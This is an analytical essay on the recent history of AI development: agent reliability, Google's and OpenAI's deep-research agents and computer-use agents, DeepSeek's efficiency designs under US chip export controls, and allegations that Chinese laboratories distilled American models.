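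Small errors add up quickly in such a loop. If each action succeeds with probability p and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a task of n actions succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 actions, 95 per cent reliability per action gives a 36 per cent chance of success, and 99 per cent reliability gives an 82 per cent chance. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the formula underestimates their success rate, but it shows how a modest improvement in a model can make a useless agent usable.

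A deep-research agent plans, searches, reads, revises its plan and writes a report. In Latent Space's *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), two leaders of Google's project demonstrated their agent by asking it how milk and meat regulations differ between the United States and Europe. The model first divided the question into parts and showed the user this plan. It then worked on several parts at once, using one tool to search and another to read further into a page. It used what it read to decide what to look for next. If it found that the European Union allowed certain additives, it could check whether the American regulator did too. At the end it compared sources that disagreed, drafted a report, criticised the draft and rewrote it.

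### Published ancestors and shared tests

Both kinds of agent had precursors. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to search the web, follow links, quote passages and answer with references. In 2022 Adept, an American start-up, demonstrated a model that operated a web browser from typed instructions. University researchers then built tests for such agents, including WebArena in 2023 and OSWorld in 2024.

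WebArena tests agents on private copies of typical websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum, while OSWorld tests them on a complete operating system. These tests gave every developer the same target and showed how far ahead a rival was. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, when the next-best system that worked from screenshots had 7.7. Claude scored 22.0 per cent under a more generous setting, according to PPC Land. Three months later OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported 38.1 per cent for the model behind Operator and 72.4 for people. Later models have scored much higher than these first systems.

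OpenAI's advantage was much smaller on tests that involved only websites. Its model scored 58.1 per cent on WebArena, where the best specialised browsing agent had already scored 57.1. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, it only matched the best such agent, at 87.0 per cent. The advance was to reach these scores using only a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, which also work in other programs.

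### What the developers disclosed about training

OpenAI trained Operator with supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Supervised learning, in which a model imitates correct examples, taught it to read a screen and click accurately. The training data included recordings of people solving tasks on a computer. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to surprises.

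Anthropic disclosed less, and did not say whether Claude learned by imitation, reinforcement learning or both. It trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. ByteDance's *UI-TARS* (2025) describes a general move from frameworks that connect separate modules to a "native agent model" that learns to see the screen, reason and act by itself.

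OpenAI trained deep research with the reinforcement learning methods behind o1, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025). A report has no single right answer, so OpenAI mixed tasks that had known answers with open-ended ones that came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric.

Google's agent also ran on a model with extra training for this job, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The project's leaders said the hard part was teaching it to plan in any subject without making it forget what it knew. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* describes training in planning, research and synthesis but does not mention reinforcement learning.

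| | Computer use | Google Deep Research | Operator | OpenAI deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Launch | 22 October 2024 | 11 December 2024 | 23 January 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Model at launch | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Based on GPT-4o | Based on o3 |
| Extra training for the task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes |

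Other developers built agents without specially training the model. Josh Tobin, a leader of OpenAI's project, had worked at a start-up that wrote out the sequence of steps by hand and let a language model make decisions at certain points. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, he said that this approach produces a prototype quickly but soon fails in practice, because nobody can foresee every situation and the model never learned to make those particular decisions. Tobin was promoting a product that relied on special training, but his explanation is plausible.

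The test scores support him only in part. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects, OpenAI's agent scored 26.6 per cent and o1 scored 9.1. But the agent could search the web and run code, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training alone. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that often require browsing, the agent averaged 67.4 per cent on a single attempt. The previous record, set by an outside team, was 63.6. Google published no such scores at launch, and its project leaders argued that the available tests did not represent what users wanted.

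Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research products shared the same idea but, as far as outsiders can tell, used different methods. Google credited its experience in web search and a million-token context window, which let the model keep hundreds of pages in context, while OpenAI credited reasoning. The methods became more similar only after both products had launched, when Google moved Deep Research to a reasoning model and reported much better results.

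### When the work began

OpenAI's deep research project appears to have started about a year before its launch. Isa Fulford said in the February 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital that she and a colleague had started it "maybe around a year ago". The company's reasoning models were doing well at mathematics and science, and the pair wanted to try the same training on everyday work. She also said she had been using the model "for months", so OpenAI had a working version well before the release.

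This is one participant's memory, and developers like to appear early, but Tobin's account gives it some support. He rejoined OpenAI around August 2024, about six months before the interview, and recalled that deep research was among the projects he looked at then.

Google had a working demonstration by the same month. Android Authority's *Google wants to take research out of your hands with Gemini* (2024) reported that Google showed a feature called "Research with Gemini" on 13 August. The feature drew up a research plan, read pages across the web and produced a report with links to its sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gemini Research* quotes a Google executive as saying that the user would approve the plan first. Google launched almost exactly this product in December. The demonstration came a month before OpenAI released o1, so o1's success can't have prompted it.

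The two companies probably arrived at the idea independently. By OpenAI's account, its project was several months old when Google first showed anything, and Google had its design before OpenAI had announced a reasoning model or a research agent. WebGPT had already made the basic loop public, so the idea was a small step for both companies, although making it reliable took many months. OpenAI may not have chosen the name independently, because Google had used "Deep Research" for almost eight weeks when OpenAI adopted it, and a company can rename a product quickly.

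The evidence about computer use is thinner. Anthropic wrote that its breakthrough took a great deal of trial and error, but gave no dates. The *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* lists the upgraded Claude's knowledge cut-off as April 2024, the same as the original's. That suggests Anthropic added computer use by training an existing model further, which could have taken a few months or much longer.

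The evidence for the others is mainly rumours. In late 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was preparing an agent called Operator for January, according to *Analyzing OpenAI Operator*. When Google launched Deep Research in December, Tom's Guide mentioned a rumoured Google browser agent called Jarvis. Both projects were therefore under way before Operator came out, but nothing establishes that they began before Anthropic's October release. UI-TARS and Operator appeared in the same month, too close together for either team to have built its model in response to the other's. Anthropic's release three months earlier could have encouraged both teams.

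### Three explanations of the cluster

One explanation is that models had become good enough to be useful as agents. This is likely because an agent's success depends on getting many actions right in a row, so developers with models of similar quality would reach the point of usefulness at about the same time. Anthropic wrote that its earlier work on images and tool use had laid the groundwork, and Fulford said that OpenAI finally had a way of training models that could handle such tasks. But Google had announced Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, ten months before it launched an agent based on that model. Better models can explain why these agents appeared in 2024 and 2025 rather than in 2021, but not why so many launches fell within four months.

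Rivals may also have rushed to release products they already had. Operator was unreliable at launch. In OpenAI's trials, it created a shopping list in a to-do app in 10 of 10 attempts, but found a house that met several conditions in only 3 of 10. In 100 typical tasks without safeguards, it made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. It also ran on a version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI was about to release an agent based on the stronger o3. Four months later, OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one based on o3. Haste would explain all this, but so would a long project that had begun with the older model.

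The developers gave other reasons for releasing early. OpenAI said it wanted feedback from real use. Anthropic argued that it was safer to introduce computer use while its models were still fairly weak than to add it later to a dangerous one. Operator came out in January, the month Bloomberg had predicted, which is also evidence against a last-minute reaction. OpenAI may still have chosen January because of Anthropic.

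Copying best explains the last launches. In the spoken introduction to the Latent Space interview, available on Metacast, the host counted "a dozen" open and closed clones since OpenAI's launch, including those of Perplexity and xAI. All of these appeared in under three weeks, which is enough time to write prompts and a search loop around an existing model, or to finish and rename a project already in progress, but hardly enough to conceive and train a new agent. Open-source programs such as GPTResearcher already offered a starting point. One of Google's project leaders said in the interview that everyone in the industry sees good ideas and wants to "replicate and build off of" them, and that he had noticed some of Google's ideas in other products.

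OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Google's agent, given the start date Fulford described. The two products also began tasks differently. Google's showed the user a plan to edit, because its designers thought people new to a subject might not know what to ask for, while OpenAI's asked the user questions. AI Engineer's *Aarush Selvan* credits Selvan with originating Gemini Deep Research. He now works at OpenAI but was still at Google when OpenAI's version came out, so OpenAI did not get the idea by hiring him.

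Launch dates alone can't establish which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict launches close together. Nor can they establish which developer was ahead. Google launched its deep-research agent 53 days before OpenAI launched its own, and had demonstrated it in August, 173 days before OpenAI's launch. But OpenAI may have started work first, since Google has given no starting date. Developers had also built more than they launched. Google had a version that researched for about 15 minutes, but released the five-minute one because it feared that users wouldn't wait.

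## Chinese developers' designs under chip export controls, 2024 to 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rule covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market. A second rule, in October 2023, limited total performance regardless of link speed, which also ruled out the H800. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s. The network connecting them was designed to support up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number down.

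Since 2024, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have published designs that use chips more efficiently, and many observers have concluded that a shortage of chips made the developers inventive. If so, export controls might also make parallel discovery less likely, because developers with plenty of chips would have less reason to look for the same designs.

### Latent attention

After comparing a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, a transformer mixes together those tokens' values, vectors that carry their content, giving more weight to those whose keys matched best. It does this in many parallel units called heads. To avoid recalculating every key and value for each new token, the program keeps them in memory. V3 has 128 heads in each layer, with 128 numbers per key and per value, so ordinary attention would store

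2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

numbers per token and layer. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would take up 512 gigabytes, more than the memory of six H800s.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed version instead. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model multiplies the token's vector h, which has 7,168 entries, by a table of weights to get a latent vector c with only 512:

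c = W_D × h.

Two more tables turn c into keys and values for all the heads:

k = W_K × c and v = W_V × c.

The program needs to keep only c and a small extra key of 64 numbers, 576 numbers in total. This is 1/57 of what ordinary attention keeps, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 gigabytes.

The extra key is there because of rotary position embedding. Without rotation, the model never has to rebuild the full keys, because

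q · (W_K × c) = (W_Kᵀ × q) · c.

DeepSeek's model can convert the query q once and compare it directly with the stored latents. Rotating the main keys to encode position would insert a different rotation between q and the key matrix W_K for each distance between tokens, so a single conversion would no longer work. DeepSeek therefore left the main keys unrotated and put the position into an extra key that all heads share.

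The factor of 57 overstates the advance, because other developers had already reduced this memory by letting heads share keys and values, which Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 uses 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which share keys and values. If V3's heads shared eight sets of keys and values, as is common, each layer would store 2,048 numbers per token, 3.6 times as many as with latent attention. Based on its tests of V2, DeepSeek says that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention.

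### Eight-bit training

Developers usually train language models with 16 bits per number. V3 uses eight for most of its multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values. In DeepSeek's format, the largest is 448 and the smallest above zero is about 0.002, so the program first multiplies the numbers by a scale factor that brings the largest to 448.

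One outlier can make this scaling fail. If most of the numbers are near 0.001 but one is 1,000, the scale factor is 0.448, which turns 0.001 into about 0.0004, and that rounds to zero. DeepSeek gave each group of 128 numbers its own factor or, for weights, each block of 128 × 128. In a group whose largest number is 0.01, the factor is 44,800, so 0.001 becomes 44.8. This rounds to 44, an error of about 2 per cent.

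The chip also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's program therefore moves the running total to more precise registers after every 128 products. It also keeps sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

DeepSeek compared eight-bit and 16-bit training on a model with 16 billion parameters and another with 230 billion, using about a trillion tokens for each. The two methods' losses differed by less than 0.25 per cent. But the smaller model's training broke down when DeepSeek used the 128 × 128 blocks for one set of training signals as well as for weights.

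The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* claims the first demonstration of eight-bit training on an extremely large model. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no open large model had used it before, and note that Nvidia's software had supported it for some time. V3's fine-grained scale factors resemble microscaling, a scheme other engineers published in 2023. Nvidia had announced support for microscaling in its next generation of chips before V3 came out, so it can't have got the idea from V3.

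### Hiding the communication

V3's tokens have to travel between chips to reach their experts. During training, this takes about as long as the calculations, so doing the two in turn would take about twice as long as doing them at once. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two batches of data so that the chips calculate for one while they exchange tokens for the other. To do this, DeepSeek had to keep two copies of the model's parameters and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

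DeepSeek also changed the router in V3 so that it sends each token to at most four servers. Each server holds eight chips, and the links inside a server are about four times as fast as those between servers. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, it would have to cross the slow links eight times. With the limit, the token crosses to each server once, at most four times in total, and the fast internal links then carry it to the right chips.

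A third choice was to avoid tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each multiplication and exchange results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say tensor parallelism was inefficient over the H800's reduced-bandwidth links.

### What V3 cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that training took 2.788 million processor-hours, including 2.664 million for pretraining, and cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only the final run and excludes earlier research and test runs. Two of those test runs compared eight-bit with 16-bit training on a 230-billion-parameter model. Together they took about 7 per cent as many operations as V3's pretraining, if the model had 21 billion active parameters like the similar-sized V2. A rental price also leaves out salaries and the cost of building a cluster. Mercer and colleagues repeat an estimate that V3 cost a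 fiftieth as much as comparable models, but such a ratio means little unless both figures include the same expenses.

Most of the real saving came from the mixture-of-experts design, which Google researchers had adapted to large language models years earlier. According to Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 needs 250 billion operations per training token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 2,448 billion, nearly ten times as many. Eight-bit arithmetic and perfect overlap of computation with communication between chips could each have cut training time by half at most.

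### Two sparse-attention papers in February 2025

Attention requires more computation in long texts because the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, estimate that it accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the time needed to write a token when the context is 64,000 tokens long. Their design, NSA, came from DeepSeek, and Moonshot published its own, Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), in the same month. The two papers came out within days of each other, since MoBA's arXiv number, listed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), is slightly later than NSA's.

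NSA processes the earlier text in three ways:

1. It compresses each block of tokens into a single summary key and value, and the query attends to these summaries.
2. The scores from that step show which blocks matter most, and the query attends to every token in the best few.
3. The query also attends to all the most recent tokens.

The output is a weighted sum of the three results,

o = g₁ × A(summaries) + g₂ × A(selected blocks) + g₃ × A(recent tokens),

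where A is ordinary attention over the items in brackets and the model learns to set each weight g between 0 and 1. Suppose that a text of 64,000 tokens has blocks of 64, and that the model selects 16 blocks and looks at the last 512 tokens. The query then meets 1,000 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, about 25 times fewer items than with full attention.

MoBA is simpler than NSA. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a router picks a few blocks for each query according to how well the query matches their keys, and the query attends only to those blocks. This is the mixture-of-experts idea with blocks of text in place of experts. MoBA uses block summaries only to choose blocks, whereas NSA also feeds them into its output.

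The teams differed more in their engineering. Yuan and colleagues chose blocks partly because graphics processors read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data, and they wrote fast code for their design. Their 27-billion-parameter model, trained with this design on 260 billion tokens, matched or beat full attention on average. MoBA lacked an efficient implementation for graphics processors, according to Xiao and colleagues at MIT and Nvidia. They found that smaller blocks should make MoBA's router more accurate but were slow to process, so they wrote software to speed them up. *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) continued the work on MoBA's speed.

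DeepSeek's NSA and Moonshot's MoBA are probably a case of independent discovery, though a modest one. The papers appeared within a few days of each other, which is hardly enough time to design, test and write up such a system, so neither team is likely to have started from the other's paper. Moonshot may have hurried its release after seeing DeepSeek's, but that would affect only the date. Both designs drew heavily on earlier work. The NSA paper cites several methods from 2024 that already selected blocks of stored keys and values in trained models, and the remaining step was to train a model with block selection from the start. Staff at the two companies could also have shared the idea in conversation, and the papers can't rule that out.

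### From V3.2 to V4

DeepSeek soon moved away from selecting blocks. V3.2, from late 2025, has a small extra component, the indexer, that scores earlier tokens individually and passes only the best to the main attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines this with compression. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry and let the indexer choose among the entries. Its score for entry s is

I(s) = Σ w_h × max(0, q_h · K_s),

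where K_s is the entry's key, and each of the indexer's heads h has its own query q_h and weight w_h. Other layers compress much more heavily and then attend to everything that is left.

At a context length of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 per cent of its memory for keys and values. Some of this reduction comes from storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits, not from the new attention.

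Other Chinese developers turned to linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a table S of fixed size. In the simplest version, each token updates the table and the query reads from it:

S_new = S_old + v × kᵀ, and o = S_new × q.

With 128 numbers per key and value, the table has 16,384 entries per head, as many as ordinary attention stores for 64 tokens, and it stays that size however long the text is. Because thousands of tokens share the table, the model can lose exact details. MiniMax-01 (January 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September) and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October) all kept some layers of full attention to reduce this problem. MiniMax used one for every seven linear layers, and the others used one for every three. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear are weak evidence of independent discovery, because both built on Gated DeltaNet, a published design from researchers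 at MIT and Nvidia, and Kimi Linear came out after Qwen3-Next.

The history of Muon is easier to follow. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns error signals into changes to the weights. It treats each table of weights as a whole and rescales the proposed change so that it is equally strong in every direction. To do this, it repeatedly applies a formula that pushes the strength s of each direction towards 1. In V4's last two rounds, the formula is

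s_new = 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵,

which takes a strength of 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.999. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his colleagues introduced Muon in 2024, Moonshot adapted it to large language models in 2025, and DeepSeek then used it for V4 with credit to both. This was diffusion through publication from start to finish.

### Did scarcity cause the inventions?

Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors in January 2025. According to the notes, efficiency was the main option open to China because of the restrictions, and DeepSeek may have been "forced" onto its path. The notes also give an estimate of DeepSeek's older A100 chips, 10,000, and of its H800s, perhaps 3,000, and reject an American executive's claim that it had 50,000 chips. Mercer and colleagues also saw the Chinese models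 of early 2025 as a response to limited data and compute, and thought American policy might have unintentionally encouraged innovation.

One can test the claim by asking which hardware limit each design answers.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Value without export controls |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | H800's reduced links | Probably small |
| At most four servers per token | Slow links between servers | At least as great |
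| DualPipe | Time lost to communication | Smaller with faster links, but still useful |
| Latent attention | Memory for long texts | Full |
| Eight-bit training | Cost of arithmetic | Full |
| Sparse and linear attention | Cost of long texts | Full |
| Muon | Slow or unstable training | Full |

Only the first of these design choices clearly follows from the restriction specific to the H800, and it was a decision not to use an existing technique. The four-server rule deals with the links between servers, while the H800's slower links are inside them. Those internal links are more than twice as fast on the H100, so sending a token to a server once and passing it on internally should work even better there. DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4. The imprecise addition that complicated eight-bit training affects the whole chip generation, including the H100.

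Scarcity could still have affected what DeepSeek chose to work on. According to the meeting notes, small companies have to put efficiency first, while large ones want the best model as soon as possible, and methods that help on 2,000 chips may not work on 10,000, where stability matters more. This is plausible, but a shortage of money would have the same effect, and a start-up can be short of money without export controls. Scarcity also makes discovery harder, because a developer with few chips can test fewer ideas. The notes suggest that DeepSeek might have done better with 100,000 chips or more. Not every company under the controls responded with new designs. iFlytek, for example, trained a reasoning model entirely on Chinese hardware, according to Mercer and colleagues.

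Developers elsewhere have since adopted several of the designs, which suggests that they are useful even without a chip shortage. Mistral's Large 3, from December 2025, uses latent attention and has almost the same layout as V3. Arcee's method for balancing experts resembles one in V3, which gives each expert a bias that makes the router more or less likely to choose it. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The meeting notes also mention a report that Meta was trying to reproduce DeepSeek's work. DeepSeek has adopted ideas from others too. *DeepSeek-V4* credits OpenAI, among others, for a trick that lets an attention head ignore the whole text when nothing in it is relevant. DeepSeek's methods have also been used on other chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) uses DeepSeek's H800 set-up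 as a reference for running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's hardware, and DeepSeek tested V4's overlap of communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

The apparent link between scarcity and invention may also be partly due to differences in what developers publish. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their designs in detail, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reveal little about theirs. A closed developer could have trained in eight bits before DeepSeek, since Nvidia's software already allowed it, or could have its own way of compressing keys and values. The participants in the Chinese meeting thought OpenAI and others might be hiding good models. There is no public evidence that closed developers had these techniques first, but they had strong reasons to look for them, because halving the cost of serving a model saves the most money for the company with the most users. The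 publication dates of the Chinese papers are therefore only the latest possible dates of discovery.

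## Telling independent discovery from leaks, rumours and copying

A dated preprint, code release or conference submission proves that a developer had a technique by that date. If two papers come out so close together that nobody could have done the work in between, as with DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, neither team can have started from the other's paper. But one team could still have learned of the other's work through a conversation or rumour months earlier. Dated training logs would be much better evidence, but companies rarely publish them.

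Acknowledgements are most convincing when they go against the writer's interests. Meta's researchers gave up sole credit for position interpolation when they named kaiokendev, so their account deserves more trust than a company's bare statement that it worked alone.

A model's training-data cut-off is the date of the newest text in its pretraining data. A model with a cut-off of August 2024 can't have picked up anything from o1 in pretraining, because OpenAI released o1 in September. But a developer can later fine-tune the same model on a rival's newest outputs without changing its official cut-off.

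Developers who took different routes to a result, or failed in different ways first, probably worked separately, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did on their reasoning models. Shared quirks suggest copying, because two teams may both choose a good idea on its merits but are unlikely to make the same odd mistake unless it has a common source.

A researcher who moves to a rival has an opportunity to pass on secrets, but the move doesn't prove that they did. If nobody moved, secrets could still have leaked in other ways.

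It also helps to compare what a rival's launch revealed with what the later developer needed to know. The o1 announcement, for instance, did not explain how OpenAI had rewarded the model. A later developer with a working reward must have devised it, read about it elsewhere or heard about it privately.

Outsiders can also repeat a published method using data that contains no output from the rival's models. If they succeed, the developer did not need to copy, though it may have done so. Such data is hard to find because text written by language models has spread across the web. The most convincing replications start from a base model whose training data predates the rival's release.

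### The dispute over DeepSeek-R1

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. The two statements are compatible because Chen was talking about ideas and the allegation was about data.

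Chen's statement is strong evidence of independent discovery, since OpenAI had more to gain from calling R1 a copy. It is also one of the few public signs that R1's method resembles o1's, because OpenAI never published o1's method. But Chen could hardly know what DeepSeek's staff had heard before they began, and he said "some", so DeepSeek may have missed other ideas or got them elsewhere.

DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025.

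DeepSeek made a partial admission about V3-Base, R1's base model, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It had trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, without adding synthetic data. But some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included such data in the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining.

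Those pages can't have contained much of o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI hid nearly all of it, but they could easily have contained step-by-step answers from earlier models such as GPT-4. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of the referees, points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method needs a base model that already guesses well. Such answers may therefore have mattered. The article suggests that V3-Base may have been good at guessing because of its web data, including any OpenAI outputs. It also reports that V3-Base was already more accurate than GPT-4o on reasoning problems, so V3-Base probably didn't get all its skill from OpenAI's older models.

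R1's later training data came mostly from DeepSeek's own models. About 600,000 of its 800,000 fine-tuning examples were correct solutions from an unfinished version of R1. The other 200,000, on subjects such as writing and translation, came partly from the set DeepSeek had used to fine-tune V3. DeepSeek's statement about web pages and e-books covers only the base model, so it doesn't show where the V3 fine-tuning set came from.

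R1-Zero is the best evidence that the method works without copied reasoning, because it had no fine-tuning stage where anyone could have added such reasoning. Its large gains in mathematics would still be evidence of this even if someone proved that R1's fine-tuning data included OpenAI's outputs.

Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100 per cent sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without those examples. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Readers of AI papers can rarely inspect the training data, so this is a modest standard.

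They can't inspect it here either, because DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher who published a critical review of DeepSeek's paper complains that the main text covers the training data in one sentence, and that the 83-page supplement counts the problems but doesn't explain where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected it. This is slightly unfair, because the supplement names some sources, including 5,151 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder. But it has no comparable breakdown of the web pages, which matter most to this dispute.

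DeepSeek probably developed the method itself, starting from its own published algorithm and encouraged by o1. But its data included some of OpenAI's work, at least indirectly, though the amount is unknown.

### Distillation that looks like rediscovery

In the autumn of 2024, several teams claimed to have reproduced o1. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) wrote that undisclosed distillation was widespread in such work. They didn't establish how many teams had done it, but they showed how easy it was by openly doing it themselves.

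A university team started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an Alibaba model that was already good at mathematics, and fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long solutions distilled from o1. By 22 November, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, the team's model had solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview. On a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 87.2 per cent and o1-preview scored 85.5. One extra AIME problem means very little, and OpenAI's o1-mini solved 21. But anyone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the team had rediscovered OpenAI's method.

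The same team had earlier tried to construct long solutions with tree search, but found this slow and resource-intensive. Distillation used fewer resources and was more reliable, but the team didn't learn from it how OpenAI had trained o1. DeepSeek, by contrast, published a procedure for R1 that brings out the ability in a base model, and other laboratories have got good results with it.

Huang and colleagues also argued that a distilled model can't go far beyond its teacher. This gives only a weak test of independence, because a developer can distil a rival's model and then improve the distilled model with its own reinforcement learning.

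### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's progress depended on "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. DeepSeek had not commented publicly when Liu reported this. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

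MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in the finding, partly because unnamed companies had seen similar activity. DeepSeek's share was about 1 per cent but could still have been useful, given that Huang and colleagues needed only tens of thousands of examples. The totals don't show which models, if any, the exchanges helped to train. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 accounts in the same way, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*.

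The dispute then moved to Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most sophisticated model, to develop K3 (Reuters, *China’s Moonshot tapped Anthropic’s Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). Several AI experts replied that he had given no evidence and that a model's outputs are not under copyright (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between Fable's public release and K3's.

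China's Ministry of Commerce made the same argument five days later in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the Americans had no evidence for their claims and had ignored the "extremely short interval" between Chinese and American releases.

Fifteen days is far too short to build K3 from scratch, which is evidence that Moonshot did not make it mainly from Fable. The short interval is only weak evidence against distillation in general, because developers can fine-tune a finished base model in days. Anthropic's February allegation also concerned earlier versions of Claude, which were available long before Fable.

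On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports OpenAI's claim that a campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning began on 1 July, peaked on 24 and 25 July with up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one group, but believed that the core had links to Moonshot.

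The peak came more than a week after Moonshot released K3, so outputs from those two days can't have gone into the released version, though they could have helped to train a successor. Only outputs from the first two weeks of the campaign could have contributed to K3.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study that found K3 unusually likely, compared with other open models, to continue Claude's reasoning as Claude would. A shared quirk like this is stronger evidence of copying than a launch date, but it can't show how Claude's text reached K3 or how much K3 gained from it.

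In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that these disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. Even if all the allegations are true, they concern data, and Claude's answers don't reveal how to design an efficient network. Shen notes that some researchers pointed to K3's technical innovations.

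The Chinese ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. American developers have certainly used Moonshot's models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its Composer 2 agent. The American developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model called Inkling. An American model's scores may therefore also partly reflect another developer's work.

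### Why an existence proof is so hard to exclude

Distillation leaves traces in the victim's access records and sometimes in the new model's writing. A leaked recipe may leave traces in code. A company that learns from a competitor's launch that something is possible may leave no trace. Its managers move chips and staff to one project and drop others. Its researchers then do all the technical work and can honestly say they found the method themselves.

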